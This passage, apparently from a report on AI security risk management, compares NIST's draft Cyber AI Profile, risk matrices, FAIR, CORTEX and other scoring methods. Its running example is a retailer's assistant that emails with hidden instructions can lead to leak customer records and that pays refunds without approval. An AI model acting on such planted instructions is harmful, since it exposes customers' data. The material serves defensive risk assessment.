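NIST discussed the draft at a workshop in January 2026 and received more than 1,400 comments. The *Discussion Essay* (2026), which NIST wrote for a working session on 28 April, reports that commenters supported the Profile but found the levels confusing. They wanted clearer definitions and different names, and some wanted another level. They also asked how NIST had chosen the levels and what it means for one subcategory to have different levels in different focus areas.

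NIST accepts that the right priority depends on how an organisation uses AI and how mature its security programme is. For example, the draft puts GV.RR-02, which includes deciding who is accountable for the actions of autonomous systems, at level 3 in Secure. That may be right for a company whose AI summarises documents, but the retailer's assistant pays out money without approval, so the retailer has good reason to make that decision sooner.

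Maturity causes a similar problem. In Secure, NIST puts data inventories at level 1 and inventories of software and services at level 2. A company that doesn't yet know which of its purchased products contain AI will struggle to list the data behind them, so it may have to do the level 2 inventory first.

NIST set out four options:

1. Keep three levels, define them better and apply them consistently.
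2. Add a fourth level for work that has to come first, similar to a prerequisite.
3. Replace the levels with a rating of how far AI changes ordinary practice: minimal, significant or substantial.
4. Remove the priorities and keep the explanations and references. NIST prefers this option.

The second option would help with the inventory example, at least for companies that lack the basics. The third would separate the two ideas of priority that the draft mixes, but the result would no longer be a priority. NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026), the slides for the April session, includes a mock-up for the subcategory on managing identities and credentials. The subcategory is at level 1 in Secure but becomes "Minimal" under the third option. The labels may be placeholders, since the mock-up also has "Substantial" in the Thwart column, where NIST had found that standard practices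 apply.

NIST prefers to remove the priority levels for several reasons. Hospitals, shops and operators of critical infrastructure need different priorities. A company may already follow another CSF profile, whose priorities could conflict with these levels. AI is changing quickly, so the levels could soon be out of date. NIST also points to its existing profiles for satellite networks and for positioning and timing services, which have no priorities.

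Another reason to remove the levels is that a security team may find it harder to get money for its company's most important outcome if the Profile puts that outcome at level 3. But removing them would create a similar problem, because a team could no longer point to level 1 to justify spending on an outcome that its managers had neglected.

Most of the five themes in NIST's summary of the comments are requests to fix the priorities, and none is a request to remove them. NIST may have concluded that no fix would work for such a broad audience, and its reasons support this, but the summary alone doesn't show that commenters wanted the priorities removed.

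NIST also proposes to replace "standard cybersecurity practices apply" with "No AI-specific cybersecurity program considerations were identified." Commenters had complained that the old phrase was ambiguous and could obscure how AI changes a risk. The new phrase is more accurate because it describes what NIST looked for and did not find. Under NIST's preferred definition, however, it would still mean that an existing security programme is sufficient, which is a stronger claim because NIST may have missed something.

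The matter was still open in May. A second NIST *Discussion Essay* (2026), for a session on 12 May, proposes publishing the final Profile as a spreadsheet as well as a PDF, and its sample spreadsheets still have a priority column. NIST plans an initial public draft, a third workshop and possibly a second public draft before the final version. The latest draft found is from December 2025.

A later version of the Profile may have a different name. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that an executive order directs US agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications. NIST (2026) used the new term, in a bulletin dated 9 November 2026, for a draft update of its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Many rows in the Profile cite the 2025 edition of that taxonomy. The update focuses on attacks against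 agents, which supports NIST's concern that fixed priorities would become outdated quickly.

### The AI Risk Management Framework and its twelve unranked risks

NIST's broader AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, leaves the ranking to its users. It covers harm to individuals, organisations and society, including harm from unfair or unsafe decisions that involve no security failure. The framework has four functions. Under Govern, an organisation sets up responsibilities and policies. Under Map, it establishes what a system is for and whom it could affect. Under Measure, it assesses the risks, and under Manage, it orders them by impact, likelihood and the resources available, and decides what to do about them. The framework does not prescribe how much risk is acceptable. Megas and colleagues noted in December 2025 that NIST was revising the framework.

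In July 2024, NIST added the Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1), which names twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse.

| Risk in AI 600-1 | What it covers | Related findings |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN information or capabilities | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | – |
| Confabulation | False content that the system states confidently | C |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Threats, incitement, and advice on self-harm or crime | – |
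| Data privacy | Leaks or misuse of personal data | A |
| Environmental impacts | The energy and other resources that models consume | – |
| Harmful bias or homogenization | Unfair treatment of groups, or outputs that become too alike | – |
| Human-AI configuration | Problems in how people work with AI, such as trusting it too much | C |
| Information integrity | Large-scale production of misleading content | – |
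| Information security | Easier cyberattacks, and new ways to attack AI systems | A, E |
| Intellectual property | Copying of protected works or exposure of trade secrets | – |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Abusive sexual imagery, including of children | – |
| Value chain and component integration | Third-party parts that an organisation cannot trace or check | D |

NIST lists the risks in alphabetical order, so their position doesn't indicate their importance. The risk of helping someone build a weapon comes first, though a support assistant is unlikely to do that, and the risk that covers the unsigned adapter comes last. The retailer has to decide which risks apply before it can rank them.

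The list is broader than the Cyber AI Profile but less specific about agents. Finding B has no close match. An attacker who exploits the refund tool falls under information security, but an assistant that overpays because it misread a complaint fits only loosely under human-AI configuration. Finding E has a match only when someone deliberately floods the assistant.

### Whether a public body should set the order

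A small retailer can't easily assess 106 outcomes by itself, and a default ranking gives it somewhere to start. NIST is well placed to supply that ranking because it has no security product to sell and publishes its drafts for comment. A shared ranking would also help a company tell suppliers which outcomes it expects them to achieve first. If NIST removes the levels, organisations will still have to decide which outcomes to prioritise, and some will probably adopt a ranking from a consultant or vendor with less reason to be neutral.

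The main danger is that NIST's voluntary default rankings become mandatory. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, expects that the Profile could become a "de facto benchmark" for regulators, federal agencies and plaintiffs. There is a precedent in US procurement rules, which already require contractors to implement SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of controls, according to Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* (2026). A company that postponed a level 1 outcome for good reasons might then have to defend that decision in court, with NIST's ranking used as evidence against it.

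Removing the levels would reduce this danger but not end it. A plaintiff could still cite the Profile's advice on a particular outcome, but would find it harder to argue that the company had addressed the outcomes in the wrong order.

The case for a public ranking would be stronger if the ranking depended on what the AI does. An agent that issues refunds and a tool that forecasts demand need different first steps, but all four of NIST's options would treat them the same. NIST's control overlays, scheduled for 2026 and early 2027, do separate such systems, with different volumes for predictive, generative and agentic AI. Each volume starts with a use case and a sample risk assessment, so it could justify a ranking better than a single table for all AI can.

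### Findings A to E

The Profile does not list individual flaws, so the retailer has to work out which outcomes each finding shows to be missing or incomplete. The matches below are a matter of judgment and cover only outcomes under Govern and Identify. A full list would also include outcomes on permissions and data protection under Protect, and on monitoring under Detect.

| Finding | Relevant outcome | Level in Secure |
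|---|---|---|
| A: hidden instructions in email | ID.RA-01: record vulnerabilities, including malicious input | 1 |
| | ID.AM-03: map data flows, including traffic that AI generates | 1 |
| B: refunds without limit or approval | ID.RA-03: identify threats, including manipulation of autonomous systems | 1 |
| | GV.RR-02: decide who is accountable for an AI system's actions | 3 |
| C: wrong policy answers | GV.OC-05: make sure users can recognise AI mistakes and respond to them | 1 |
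| D: unsigned model adapter | GV.SC-07: assess and monitor the risks from suppliers and their products | 1 |
| | GV.SC-06: check suppliers before entering into a relationship | 2 |
| E: no spending cap | GV.RM-02: set limits on acceptable risk, including risks from AI | 2 |

Finding C fits NIST's outcomes much better than it fits CVSS, which could not score it. An outcome can be unmet without an attacker, so staff acting on wrong answers is evidence of a gap in GV.OC-05, whatever caused the error. For finding D, the outcomes explain why the retailer should check its supplier but do not mention signatures. NIST has since suggested a standard list of what an AI component contains, which includes a field for digital signatures.

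Finding E has the weakest match, GV.RM-02. That outcome covers how much risk the organisation will accept, and a spending cap would express that decision as a figure. GV.RM-02 also applies to the refund limit in finding B.

The levels do little to rank the five findings. Four match at least one outcome at level 1, and B and D match outcomes at two different levels. Ranking each finding by its highest level would tie A, B, C and D, with E behind them. That ranking would not reflect how much money or data the retailer could lose.

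An organization can also achieve an outcome without fixing the flaw. The review that produced finding A met ID.RA-01 by identifying and recording a vulnerability, but the assistant will still send out customer records. A high level for this outcome therefore means that the retailer should be able to find such flaws, and the retailer decides separately how urgently to fix each one.

ID.RA-05 covers the use of threats, likelihoods and impacts to set priorities, and ID.RA-06 covers the choice of responses. NIST places both at level 3 in Secure because it found ordinary practice sufficient. GV.RM-06, at level 2, calls for a standard method of calculating and ranking risks. NIST adds that AI requires different treatment from other software because it is unpredictable, but leaves the choice of method to the organisation.

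## Assessing a whole system by likelihood, impact and expected loss

Many organisations rank their risks with a matrix of likelihood and impact, which a small team can fill in during one meeting. Others estimate their losses in money. With plausible figures for the retailer, the refund tool (finding B) ranks first in the matrix, but the leak of customer records (finding A) ranks first by estimated loss.

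Unlike CVSS, both methods can rank finding C, because a wrong policy answer has a likelihood and a cost even without an attacker.

### The likelihood and impact matrix

The assessor rates an event's likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 each, then multiplies the two ratings to get a score between 1 and 25. Most organisations colour the grid of scores from green to red to show which ones need attention. The ratings below are invented.

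| Finding | Likelihood | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: hidden instructions in email | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| B: refunds without limit or approval | 4 | 3 | 12 |

The retailer expects finding B to cause trouble fairly often, because dishonest customers already make false claims and the assistant can misread honest ones. A leak of customer records would be rarer but much worse. B still has the higher score, so the retailer would fix the refund tool first.

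Organisations use risk matrices for subjects as different as terrorism, road building and climate change. Cox (2008) notes in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that national and international standards encouraged their use, although little research had tested whether they improve decisions.

### Expected loss and the FAIR method

Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) replaces the ratings with estimates of how many times a year a loss event happens and how much each event costs. Multiplying the two gives the expected yearly loss.

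| Finding | Events per year | Loss per event (dollars) | Expected yearly loss (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 2,000,000 | 200,000 |
| B | 2 | 40,000 | 80,000 |

These figures are also invented, but they fit the ratings in the matrix. A is still the rare, costly event and B the frequent, cheaper one, but A now comes first by a wide margin.

An expected loss is an average over many years and may be very different from the loss in a typical year. At 0.1 events a year, finding A would cost the retailer nothing in about nine years out of ten. A small company that could not survive a loss of 2 million dollars has reason to worry about finding A more than its expected loss alone would justify.

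FAIR analysts begin with a scenario that names a threat, an asset and an effect, such as "a stranger's email makes the assistant send out customer records". They can estimate how often this would happen and what it would cost, which they can't do for "prompt injection" alone. The FAIR Institute's *A FAIR Artificial Intelligence (AI) Cyber Risk Playbook* summarises a version of the method for generative AI, called FAIR-AIR. In this version, analysts first decide which of five sources of risk apply: building a foundation model, hosting a model, using a managed model, staff using AI tools without approval, and attackers using AI. They then write scenarios, quantify them, look for the factors that drive the losses (such as the share of employees with access to sensitive data who click on phishing links), and compare ways of treating the risks.

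Comparing treatments can change the order again. Suppose separating the assistant's mail reader from its customer records would cost 150,000 dollars a year and halve the expected loss from A, saving 100,000. A refund limit would cost 5,000 dollars and cut the expected loss from B by nine tenths, saving 72,000. On these figures, the retailer should set the refund limit first, even though A is the larger risk, and look for a cheaper way to reduce A.

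### Why the matrix reverses the order

The matrix ratings understate the differences between the two findings. B's likelihood rating is twice A's, but B happens 20 times as often. A's impact rating is one and two-thirds times B's, but each occurrence of A costs 50 times as much. Multiplying the ratings therefore ranks B above A, even though A's expected loss is 2.5 times B's.

The numbers on the scales only put the levels in order. An impact of 5 is worse than an impact of 3, but the scale doesn't define how much worse, so the product of the two ratings has no fixed meaning. Adding the ratings instead would give both findings a score of 7, so a team could turn a ranking into a tie by changing the arithmetic, without any new information about the assistant.

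Cox finds that typical risk matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than a tenth. They can also give the same rating to risks of very different sizes. If the retailer assigns impact 5 to any loss above $1 million, breaches costing $2 million and $200 million get the same impact score.

His harshest finding is that when frequent events tend to be mild and rare ones severe, a matrix can be "worse than useless", because ranking the risks at random would lead to better decisions. The blog Eight to Late (2009) points out that this pattern is quite common. Findings A and B follow this pattern.

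A matrix can do worse than chance. Suppose a retailer considers a risk's frequency high if it exceeds one event a year and its loss high if it exceeds $100,000. It rates a risk Low if neither is high, Medium if one is, and High if both are.

| Events per year | Loss per event (dollars) | Rating | Expected yearly loss (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 80,000 | Low | 64,000 |
| 2 | 10,000 | Medium | 20,000 |
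| 0.1 | 300,000 | Medium | 30,000 |

The risk rated Low is more than twice as large as either risk rated Medium. Using the ratings to pick the larger of the Low risk and a Medium one would therefore always give the wrong answer, which is worse than picking at random.

Despite these problems, a matrix ranks two risks correctly if one is rated higher for both likelihood and impact and the assessor applied the scales consistently, because multiplying the ratings cannot reverse their order. The ranking can be wrong when one risk is more likely and the other more harmful, which is also when a team most needs help ranking them.

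### When ranges leave the order open

The retailer might be willing to defend a range for how many times a year finding A will happen, but it doesn't know that the number will be 0.1. The FAIR Institute recommends expressing results as ranges.

| | Finding A | Finding B |
|---|---|---|
| Events per year | 0.02 to 0.5 | 1 to 4 |
| Loss per event (dollars) | 500,000 to 8,000,000 | 20,000 to 80,000 |
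| Expected yearly loss, from both lowest to both highest (dollars) | 10,000 to 4,000,000 | 20,000 to 320,000 |

The two findings' ranges for yearly loss overlap, so either could be the larger risk. The order would be certain only if one range were entirely above the other.

The retailer can still estimate how likely each ranking is to be correct. Suppose that each range for frequency and loss has a 90 per cent chance of containing the true value, that the earlier figures are the midpoints, and that each estimate is as likely to be too high by a given factor as too low. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 74 per cent chance that A is the larger risk. To raise that to 95 per cent with the same uncertainty, A's central estimate would have to be about ten times B's instead of two and a half times.

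A retailer that only wants to minimise its average loss can decide on weaker evidence. Averaging over the whole range of possibilities raises the expected annual loss for A to about 460,000 dollars and for B to about 96,000, because the high estimates for A raise its average more than the low ones lower it. A therefore ranks first on average, although there is roughly a one in four chance that B is the larger risk.

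In practice, a team cannot rank two risks when plausible estimates make their expected losses equal and it cannot narrow those estimates. For A and B, this happens if leaks occur about once in 25 years, since 0.04 × 2,000,000 is also 80,000 dollars. The retailer then only needs to know whether a leak is likely more or less often than that. If nobody can say, it should choose by the cost of the fixes.

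A ranked list can mislead even if every estimate is right. Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?*, shows that working down a priority list may not produce the best set of fixes when their benefits are uncertain and correlated. Suppose the retailer can afford two of three fixes. Two depend on the same attack detector, which has a 50% chance of working. Each of these saves $100,000 if the detector works and nothing if it doesn't. The third, a refund limit, reliably saves $45,000.

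| Pair of fixes | If the detector works (dollars saved) | If it fails (dollars saved) | Average (dollars saved) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both detector fixes | 200,000 | 0 | 100,000 |
| One detector fix and the refund limit | 145,000 | 45,000 | 95,000 |

The two detector fixes rank first and second because each saves 50,000 dollars on average. A cautious retailer would still prefer the mixed pair, which saves a little less on average but avoids the outcome in which the retailer saves nothing.

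### CORTEX

*CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score between 0 and 1 for 29 groups of AI vulnerability. The score starts with likelihood and impact, then adds five modifiers for the setting in which an organisation uses the system.

They take likelihood from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures. A group receives a higher likelihood, from 0 to 5, if it has more incidents than the other groups. Impact, also from 0 to 5, depends on the harm, who is exposed to it and the legal consequences. Leaks of personal data score 5, for example, and hallucinations (false outputs) score 3. The two ratings go through a curve:

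*U* = 1 − e<sup>−*k* × (*L* ÷ 5) × (*I* ÷ 5)</sup>

Here *L* is likelihood, *I* is impact, and *k* controls how steeply the curve rises. The researchers use *k* = 3. They then take a weighted sum of *U* and the modifiers.

| Component | What it represents | Weight | Value for a public chat assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| *U* | Likelihood and impact | 0.35 | Varies by vulnerability |
| Context | Sensitivity of the people and purpose involved | 0.15 | 0.70 |
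| Governance | Level of regulation and oversight | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| Technical surface | Exposure and instability of the technology | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Environment | Public access and reach across borders | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Residual risk | Risk left after safeguards | 0.15 | 0.60 |

A score of 0.85 or more is Critical, 0.70 to 0.84 High, 0.50 to 0.69 Moderate and 0.30 to 0.49 Low. An organisation can change the weights.

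With the retailer's own ratings, finding A has *L* = 2 and *I* = 5. The curve gives 0.699, which contributes 0.245 after weighting. The modifiers for a public chat assistant add a total of 0.4375, so A scores 0.682, or Moderate. Finding B, with *L* = 4 and *I* = 3, scores 0.705, or High, so it ranks above A, as it did on the simple matrix.

This was bound to happen because both findings are in the same assistant and share the same modifiers, and the curve never changes the order of two products of likelihood and impact. Muhammad and colleagues likewise give all 29 groups the same modifiers in their demonstration, so multiplying likelihood by impact would produce the same ranking. The modifiers can change the order only when an organisation compares different systems or rates the modifiers separately for each vulnerability.

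They also narrow the range of scores. In the demonstration, the lowest possible score is 0.438, for a vulnerability with zero likelihood, and the highest is 0.770. A vulnerability of a public chat assistant therefore cannot be Critical under the default settings, however likely and harmful it is. With the suggested values for a diagnostic assistant in healthcare, even a vulnerability with zero likelihood scores 0.56, which is Moderate.

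The researchers want the curve to make high-risk combinations "escalate disproportionately", but it flattens as risk increases. Raising the product of likelihood and impact from 0 to 5 adds 0.158 to the final score, while raising it from 20 to 25 adds only 0.014. The governance modifier is also odd, because more mature oversight raises a company's risk score. If an external audit raised the retailer's modifier from 0.75 to 0.95, finding A would gain 0.03 and become High. Stricter regulation may make a failure more costly, but an audit should not by itself make a leak a greater risk.

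The researchers tested the method by randomly varying the inputs for the five highest-scoring and five lowest-scoring groups. They drew likelihood and impact from within 10 per cent of their starting values and the modifiers from bell curves, and calculated 1,000 scores for each group. Prompt injection originally scored 0.756. Its simulated scores had a median of 0.755, and 90 per cent of them were 0.771 or lower.

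The results are stable largely because the researchers assumed small errors. A retailer unsure whether a leak will happen once in two years or once in fifty faces uncertainty of a factor of 25, far more than 10 per cent. The simulation also cannot show whether high-scoring vulnerabilities cause larger losses, because it includes no loss figures.

Some of the reported results do not match the published formula. Muhammad and colleagues write that prompt injection is especially sensitive to the technical modifier and that leaks of personal data are especially sensitive to the environmental one, but the formula adds each modifier with the same weight for every group. They also report that lowering the residual-risk value raised some scores, although the formula would lower them.

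The likelihood ratings are based on counts of reported incidents. The researchers say they assigned each of more than 1,200 incidents to one of the 29 groups, but the counts in their table add up to 624. Prompt injection ranks third with 42 incidents, but it would not have made the top ten in OWASP's incident records. The two projects used different databases and categories, so both counts may be accurate. Even so, a likelihood of 5 only means that a group has more reports than most others.

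Muhammad and colleagues acknowledge that organisations underreport incidents and that the impact ratings rely heavily on expert judgment. They suggest that later versions could use cost estimates and connect the score to FAIR.

### Rules based on evidence of controls

Huang, Halak and Kang (2026), in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, assess how feasible an attack is given the controls that an assessor can find evidence for, instead of using likelihood. "Deterministic" means that the same evidence scores and rules always produce the same result.

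The assessor scores each control from 0 (absent) to 3 (strong) by inspecting files such as software configurations, scan reports and lists of components. For rate limits, a score of 0 means no limit, 1 a fixed limit, 2 a separate limit for each customer and 3 a limit that adapts to use. The full scheme has 62 controls.

A human-written policy then links the controls to the defences that MITRE ATLAS lists against each attack technique. Some controls are mandatory, and the weakest of them limits the strength of the defence. Others can substitute for one another, so only the strongest counts. If a defence needs both kinds, its strength is the lower of the two results.

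The policy also divides the defences against each technique into core and optional ones. A core defence blocks something the attack depends on, and no other defence can replace it. The rules then set feasibility, checking the highest level first:

| Feasibility | Condition |
|---|---|
| 3 | Any core defence has strength 0 |
| 2 | A core defence has strength 1, or an optional one has strength 0 |
| 1 | A core defence has strength 2, or an optional one has strength 1 |
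| 0 | Every core defence has strength 3 and every optional one at least 2 |

Finding D, the unsigned model adapter, shows how the rules work. Huang and colleagues suggest that the core defences against a supply-chain attack could be fixed software versions, a list of components and a published checksum or signature for each release. Readiness to respond could be an optional defence. Suppose the retailer scores 3, 2 and 0 on the core defences and 2 on the optional one. The missing signature puts feasibility at 3, however well the retailer scores on the other defences. Raising the signature score to 1 lowers feasibility to 2, and raising it to 2 lowers feasibility to 1. Feasibility reaches 0 only when all three core defences score 3.

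The framework gives each technique a feasibility rating, and the system's owner rates its impact from 0 to 3. The researchers also multiply the two ratings for each technique and add the products to get a total for the whole system. Multiplying the ratings is open to the same objection as any risk matrix, and the researchers treat the total as a rough aid rather than a measure of real risk. The framework covers only deliberate attacks, so it cannot assess finding C.

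They tested the rules in several ways. The first was a formal check with an automated solver, which searched every permitted combination of scores for a violation of four properties:

- Every result stays between 0 and 3.
- Every set of scores produces a result.
- The rules apply in the stated order.
- A stronger control never makes an attack more feasible.

The check ran 302 searches and found no violations. This is a stronger guarantee than CORTEX offers, but it covers only the rules and can't show that a control rated 3 stops a real attacker.

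The researchers then applied the framework to five open-source AI projects, using 15 controls visible in public code repositories and 54 attack techniques. They gave every technique an impact of 2 because they could not know how people used the software. When they assumed that up to eight controls in each project had risen to full strength, the summary figure fell by between 7 and 18 per cent. In every project, at least one technique stayed at maximum feasibility because some core defences were still missing.

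In a more realistic test, they copied two of the projects and added two real controls to each: an automatic list of software components and a security scan of new code. In both copies, only one of the 54 techniques changed, moving from feasibility 1 to 0.

The human scores are less repeatable than the rules. Two assessors rated 15 controls in each of two projects. They agreed exactly on 18 of the 30 scores, and 11 of the 12 disagreements were by a single level. Huang and colleagues conclude that such differences are unlikely to dominate the results. This may be too optimistic, because in seven of the disagreements only one assessor gave a zero, and a zero on a core defence raises feasibility to its maximum.

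The choice of policy also affects the ratings. Treating every linked control as mandatory gave all 54 techniques maximum feasibility in all five projects, before and after the improvements. The rules were still deterministic, but they no longer distinguished careful projects from careless ones.

The retailer would find the framework most useful for checking whether the assistant's controls improve from one release to the next. It would help little in choosing between A and B if both lack a core defence, because their order would then depend on impact ratings that the retailer would have to supply itself.

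### Defences that make an attack easier

The formal guarantee that stronger controls never increase feasibility is a reasonable rule for auditors, but it does not always hold for real defences. Aydin (2025), in *CIA+TA Risk Assessment for AI Reasoning Vulnerabilities*, measured how often attacks on a model's reasoning succeeded with and without a defence, in 12,180 trials covering seven weaknesses and seven model architectures. CIA+TA adds trust and autonomy to the usual security aims of confidentiality, integrity and availability.

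The method first calculates an inherent risk from the attack's success rate, its impact and the variation between models, and rescales it to run from 0 to 10. It then adjusts for the defence:

residual risk = inherent risk × (1 − effectiveness)

effectiveness = 1 − (success rate with the defence ÷ success rate without it)

A defence that halves the attack success rate has an effectiveness of 0.5. Effectiveness is negative if attacks succeed more often with the defence in place.

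| Weakness | Inherent risk | Median effectiveness | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overload with irrelevant material | 10.00 | 0.67 | 3.33 |
| Emotional framing | 9.64 | 0.02 | 9.41 |
| False claims planted in the context | 5.21 | −0.32 | 6.87 |
| Adopting an unsuitable role | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The defence against planted claims was a prompt telling the model to verify information. In the worst case, it increased the error rate by 135 per cent. An assessor who counted such a prompt as a control would record an improvement even though the system had become easier to fool.

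The ranking is less informative than the measurements. Aydin set impact to 1 for every weakness, so the scores mostly reflect how often attacks succeed. The rescaling also forces the lowest inherent risk to zero. Attacks meant to make a model adopt an unsuitable role received that score, although their median success rate of 21.7 per cent without a defence is not negligible. Adding a milder weakness to the list would raise their score without any change in the model.

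The effectiveness formula can be useful without the rescaling. Suppose 30 of 100 test emails make the retailer's assistant release records, and only six do after a change. The change has an effectiveness of 0.8, and if attackers try as often as before, the expected loss from finding A falls from 200,000 to 40,000 dollars. Attackers may adapt, so the retailer should repeat the test with new attacks.

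### Whether anyone can estimate the frequencies

The main objection to expected loss is that nobody knows how often AI incidents happen. Organisations keep many incidents private, and public counts of reports, like OWASP's, do not show how many systems were in use. Attackers change their methods, and companies keep giving assistants new tools, so a rate that was accurate two years ago could be wrong today. A figure such as 0.1 leaks a year may therefore be a guess, despite its apparent precision.

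Analysts may not agree on what to count. In the FAIR Institute's *How to Get Started with FAIR Analysis for GenAI Risk*, a speaker asks whether an offensive joke by an AI is a separate loss event for every person who sees it, and calls this an open question for users of the method. Finding C raises the same problem, because the retailer could count every wrong policy answer, only those that staff act on, or only those that cost money. The frequency might differ a hundredfold between these definitions, but the total loss should not change if the retailer uses the cost per event that matches its definition.

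The usual reply is that a ranking without frequencies depends on the same guesses but leaves them unstated. A team that gives finding A a likelihood of 2 has some frequency in mind. If the team means once in ten years, A's expected loss is 200,000 dollars and A ranks above B. If it means once in a hundred years, A's expected loss is 20,000 dollars and B ranks first. Two people could agree on the rating and never discover that they disagree about the order. Cox makes the related point that different users of a matrix can give the same risk opposite ratings because they interpret its categories differently.

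Writing the estimate down also lets a team break it into parts. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes risk modelling as tracing the causal paths from a hazard to a harm and estimating the likelihood and severity of each path. For finding A, the retailer might expect 50 malicious emails a year, a 2 per cent chance that each one works, and a 10 per cent chance that nobody stops the outgoing message. Multiplying these gives 0.1 leaks a year. The retailer can measure the success rate with tests and the chance of stopping a message with a drill, so only the number of malicious emails is mostly guesswork.

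This is a good argument against the matrix, but it doesn't make the estimates accurate. Managers may forget the range and remember the single figure, and a team that wants a budget can choose a frequency that justifies it. A method that doesn't estimate frequency, such as the one by Huang and colleagues, avoids this danger, but a retailer can't use it to decide whether a fix is worth its price.

Expected loss is easiest to defend as a basis for a decision when every plausible estimate leads to the same choice. The retailer can justify a refund limit costing 5,000 dollars even if finding B costs only 20,000 dollars a year, the lowest figure in its range. It has a much weaker case for spending 150,000 dollars on finding A, because the expected saving depends on a frequency it cannot confirm.

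### What loss data would have to show

Some published loss figures are illustrations, not records of actual losses. The FAIR Institute, for example, describes a 5 per cent chance that employees will leak sensitive information through a language model in the next year, at a cost of 5 million dollars, which gives an expected loss of 250,000 dollars for the year. CORTEX uses incident counts, Huang and colleagues use control scores, and Aydin uses success rates in experiments. None of the three tests its ranking against recorded financial losses.

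For frequent problems, the retailer can collect its own data. Its accounts would show refunds it later found to be false (finding B) and the monthly bill for the model (finding E). For finding C, it could sample the assistant's answers, count the errors staff acted on, and record what each one cost. A few months of records would probably improve these estimates more than a longer debate about ratings.

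Finding A is too rare for that. Even a leak that happens once in ten years would probably not appear in the retailer's first few years of records, so the retailer would need data from many companies. Insurers could supply it if they published the number of claims, the amounts paid, and the number of insured companies running similar assistants, which is needed to calculate a frequency. Paid claims would still omit losses that were uninsured or too small to claim.

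Automatic scoring does not remove this need. The FAIR Institute's *Navigating the New Frontier* describes a future in which AI agents scan suppliers' disclosures and update a company's estimated financial exposure whenever someone discovers a new vulnerability. A warning about the adapter in finding D would be valuable to the retailer, but a newly discovered flaw only shows that an attack is possible. The software would still need estimates of how often such attacks succeed and how much they cost.

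## How frameworks are mapped onto each other

The retailer may already have a procedure that covers part of the fix for finding D, the unsigned model adapter. If it has passed a general security audit, it reviews its suppliers, limits what each account can do and keeps records for the auditor. It still has to find out which of these duties apply to the assistant. A crosswalk, a table that maps the entries of one framework onto those of another, can shorten that search.

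Teams read crosswalks in both directions. A developer who has found a risk looks up the controls that might cover it, while a manager may start with the company's controls and look for risks that none of them cover. For finding D, a crosswalk could link OWASP's supply chain entry to the retailer's supplier reviews. Those reviews may never have included a model adapter, but the retailer would know which procedure to extend and who runs it.

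### How to make and record a mapping

The person making a crosswalk chooses a version of each framework, compares the entries in pairs and records which pairs are related. The simplest crosswalks record only that a link exists. NIST's guidance on mapping, Interagency Report 8477, also offers a more exact method that treats each entry as a set and describes each pair by one of five relations. Entries from different editions of OWASP's LLM list illustrate all five.

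| First entry | Relation | Second entry |
|---|---|---|
| Vector and embedding weaknesses (2025) | Equal to | Vector and embedding weaknesses (2026) |
| Model theft (2023) | Subset of (narrower) | Unbounded consumption (2026) |
| Hidden context exposure (2026) | Superset of (broader) | System prompt leakage (2025) |
| Insecure plugin design (2023) | Intersects with (overlaps) | Excessive agency (2026) |
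| Model theft (2023) | No relationship | Misinformation (2026) |

The relation between two entries matters when a team wants to reuse old work. A retailer that removed every password from its system prompt in 2025 dealt with part of system prompt leakage. The broader 2026 entry also covers tool descriptions and retrieved policy text, so the retailer has to check those too.

NIST's method also requires a reason for each link, which can be that the two entries have similar wording, similar meaning or similar results when carried out. Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) OWASP Top 10* (2026) applies the method to OWASP's list for ordinary web applications. One row links broken access control to continuous monitoring, with "functional" (similar results) as the reason, "intersects with" as the relation and a strength of 3 out of 10.

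Set relationships don't fit broken access control and continuous monitoring well, because the first is a fault and the second is an activity. An overlap between them can only mean that monitoring has some effect on the fault. Monitoring might reveal that someone is misusing an account, but it would not repair the missing access check. A company that counted this link as full coverage would overstate its protection.

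If one entry overlaps with a second, and the second overlaps with a third, the first and third may have nothing in common. For example, excessive agency overlaps with access control, and access control overlaps with locks on office doors, but a door lock doesn't limit the refunds an AI agent can issue. A team can safely chain "equal to" links, and "subset of" links that run in the same direction.

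### MITRE ATLAS and its maturity labels

Crosswalks usually take their identifiers for AI attack techniques from MITRE ATLAS, which follows the structure of ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on conventional computer systems. In both catalogues, a tactic is an attacker's goal, such as getting into a system or taking data out, and a technique is a way of achieving it. ATLAS also contains case studies, which divide a criminal incident or a researchers' exercise into steps and label each step with a technique.

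Exploiting Finding A would take several steps. The attacker puts instructions in an email (LLM prompt injection, AML.T0051) that make the assistant use its tools (AML.T0053). The customer records then leave through outgoing mail, which falls under the exfiltration tactic. The retailer can use these codes to look up similar attacks and the defences MITRE lists against them.

*Framework Mapping and Comparison*, a guide to using several frameworks together, divides the subject into what can go wrong (OWASP), how adversaries make it happen (ATLAS) and how an organisation manages the risks (NIST's AI Risk Management Framework). The codes do not rank the risks. Finding C, which concerns wrong policy answers, falls outside ATLAS because it involves no adversary, regardless of how much those answers cost the retailer.

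ATLAS labels techniques by how far they have progressed from research to real attacks. A "feasible" technique has worked in research, a "demonstrated" one has worked in a security exercise or on a realistic system, and a "realized" one has appeared in an actual attack. The "realized" label is a limited guide to priority because a single incident is enough to earn it, and it doesn't show how often attackers try the technique, how often they succeed or how much damage they do. It also depends on victims reporting what happened, as OWASP's incident records do.

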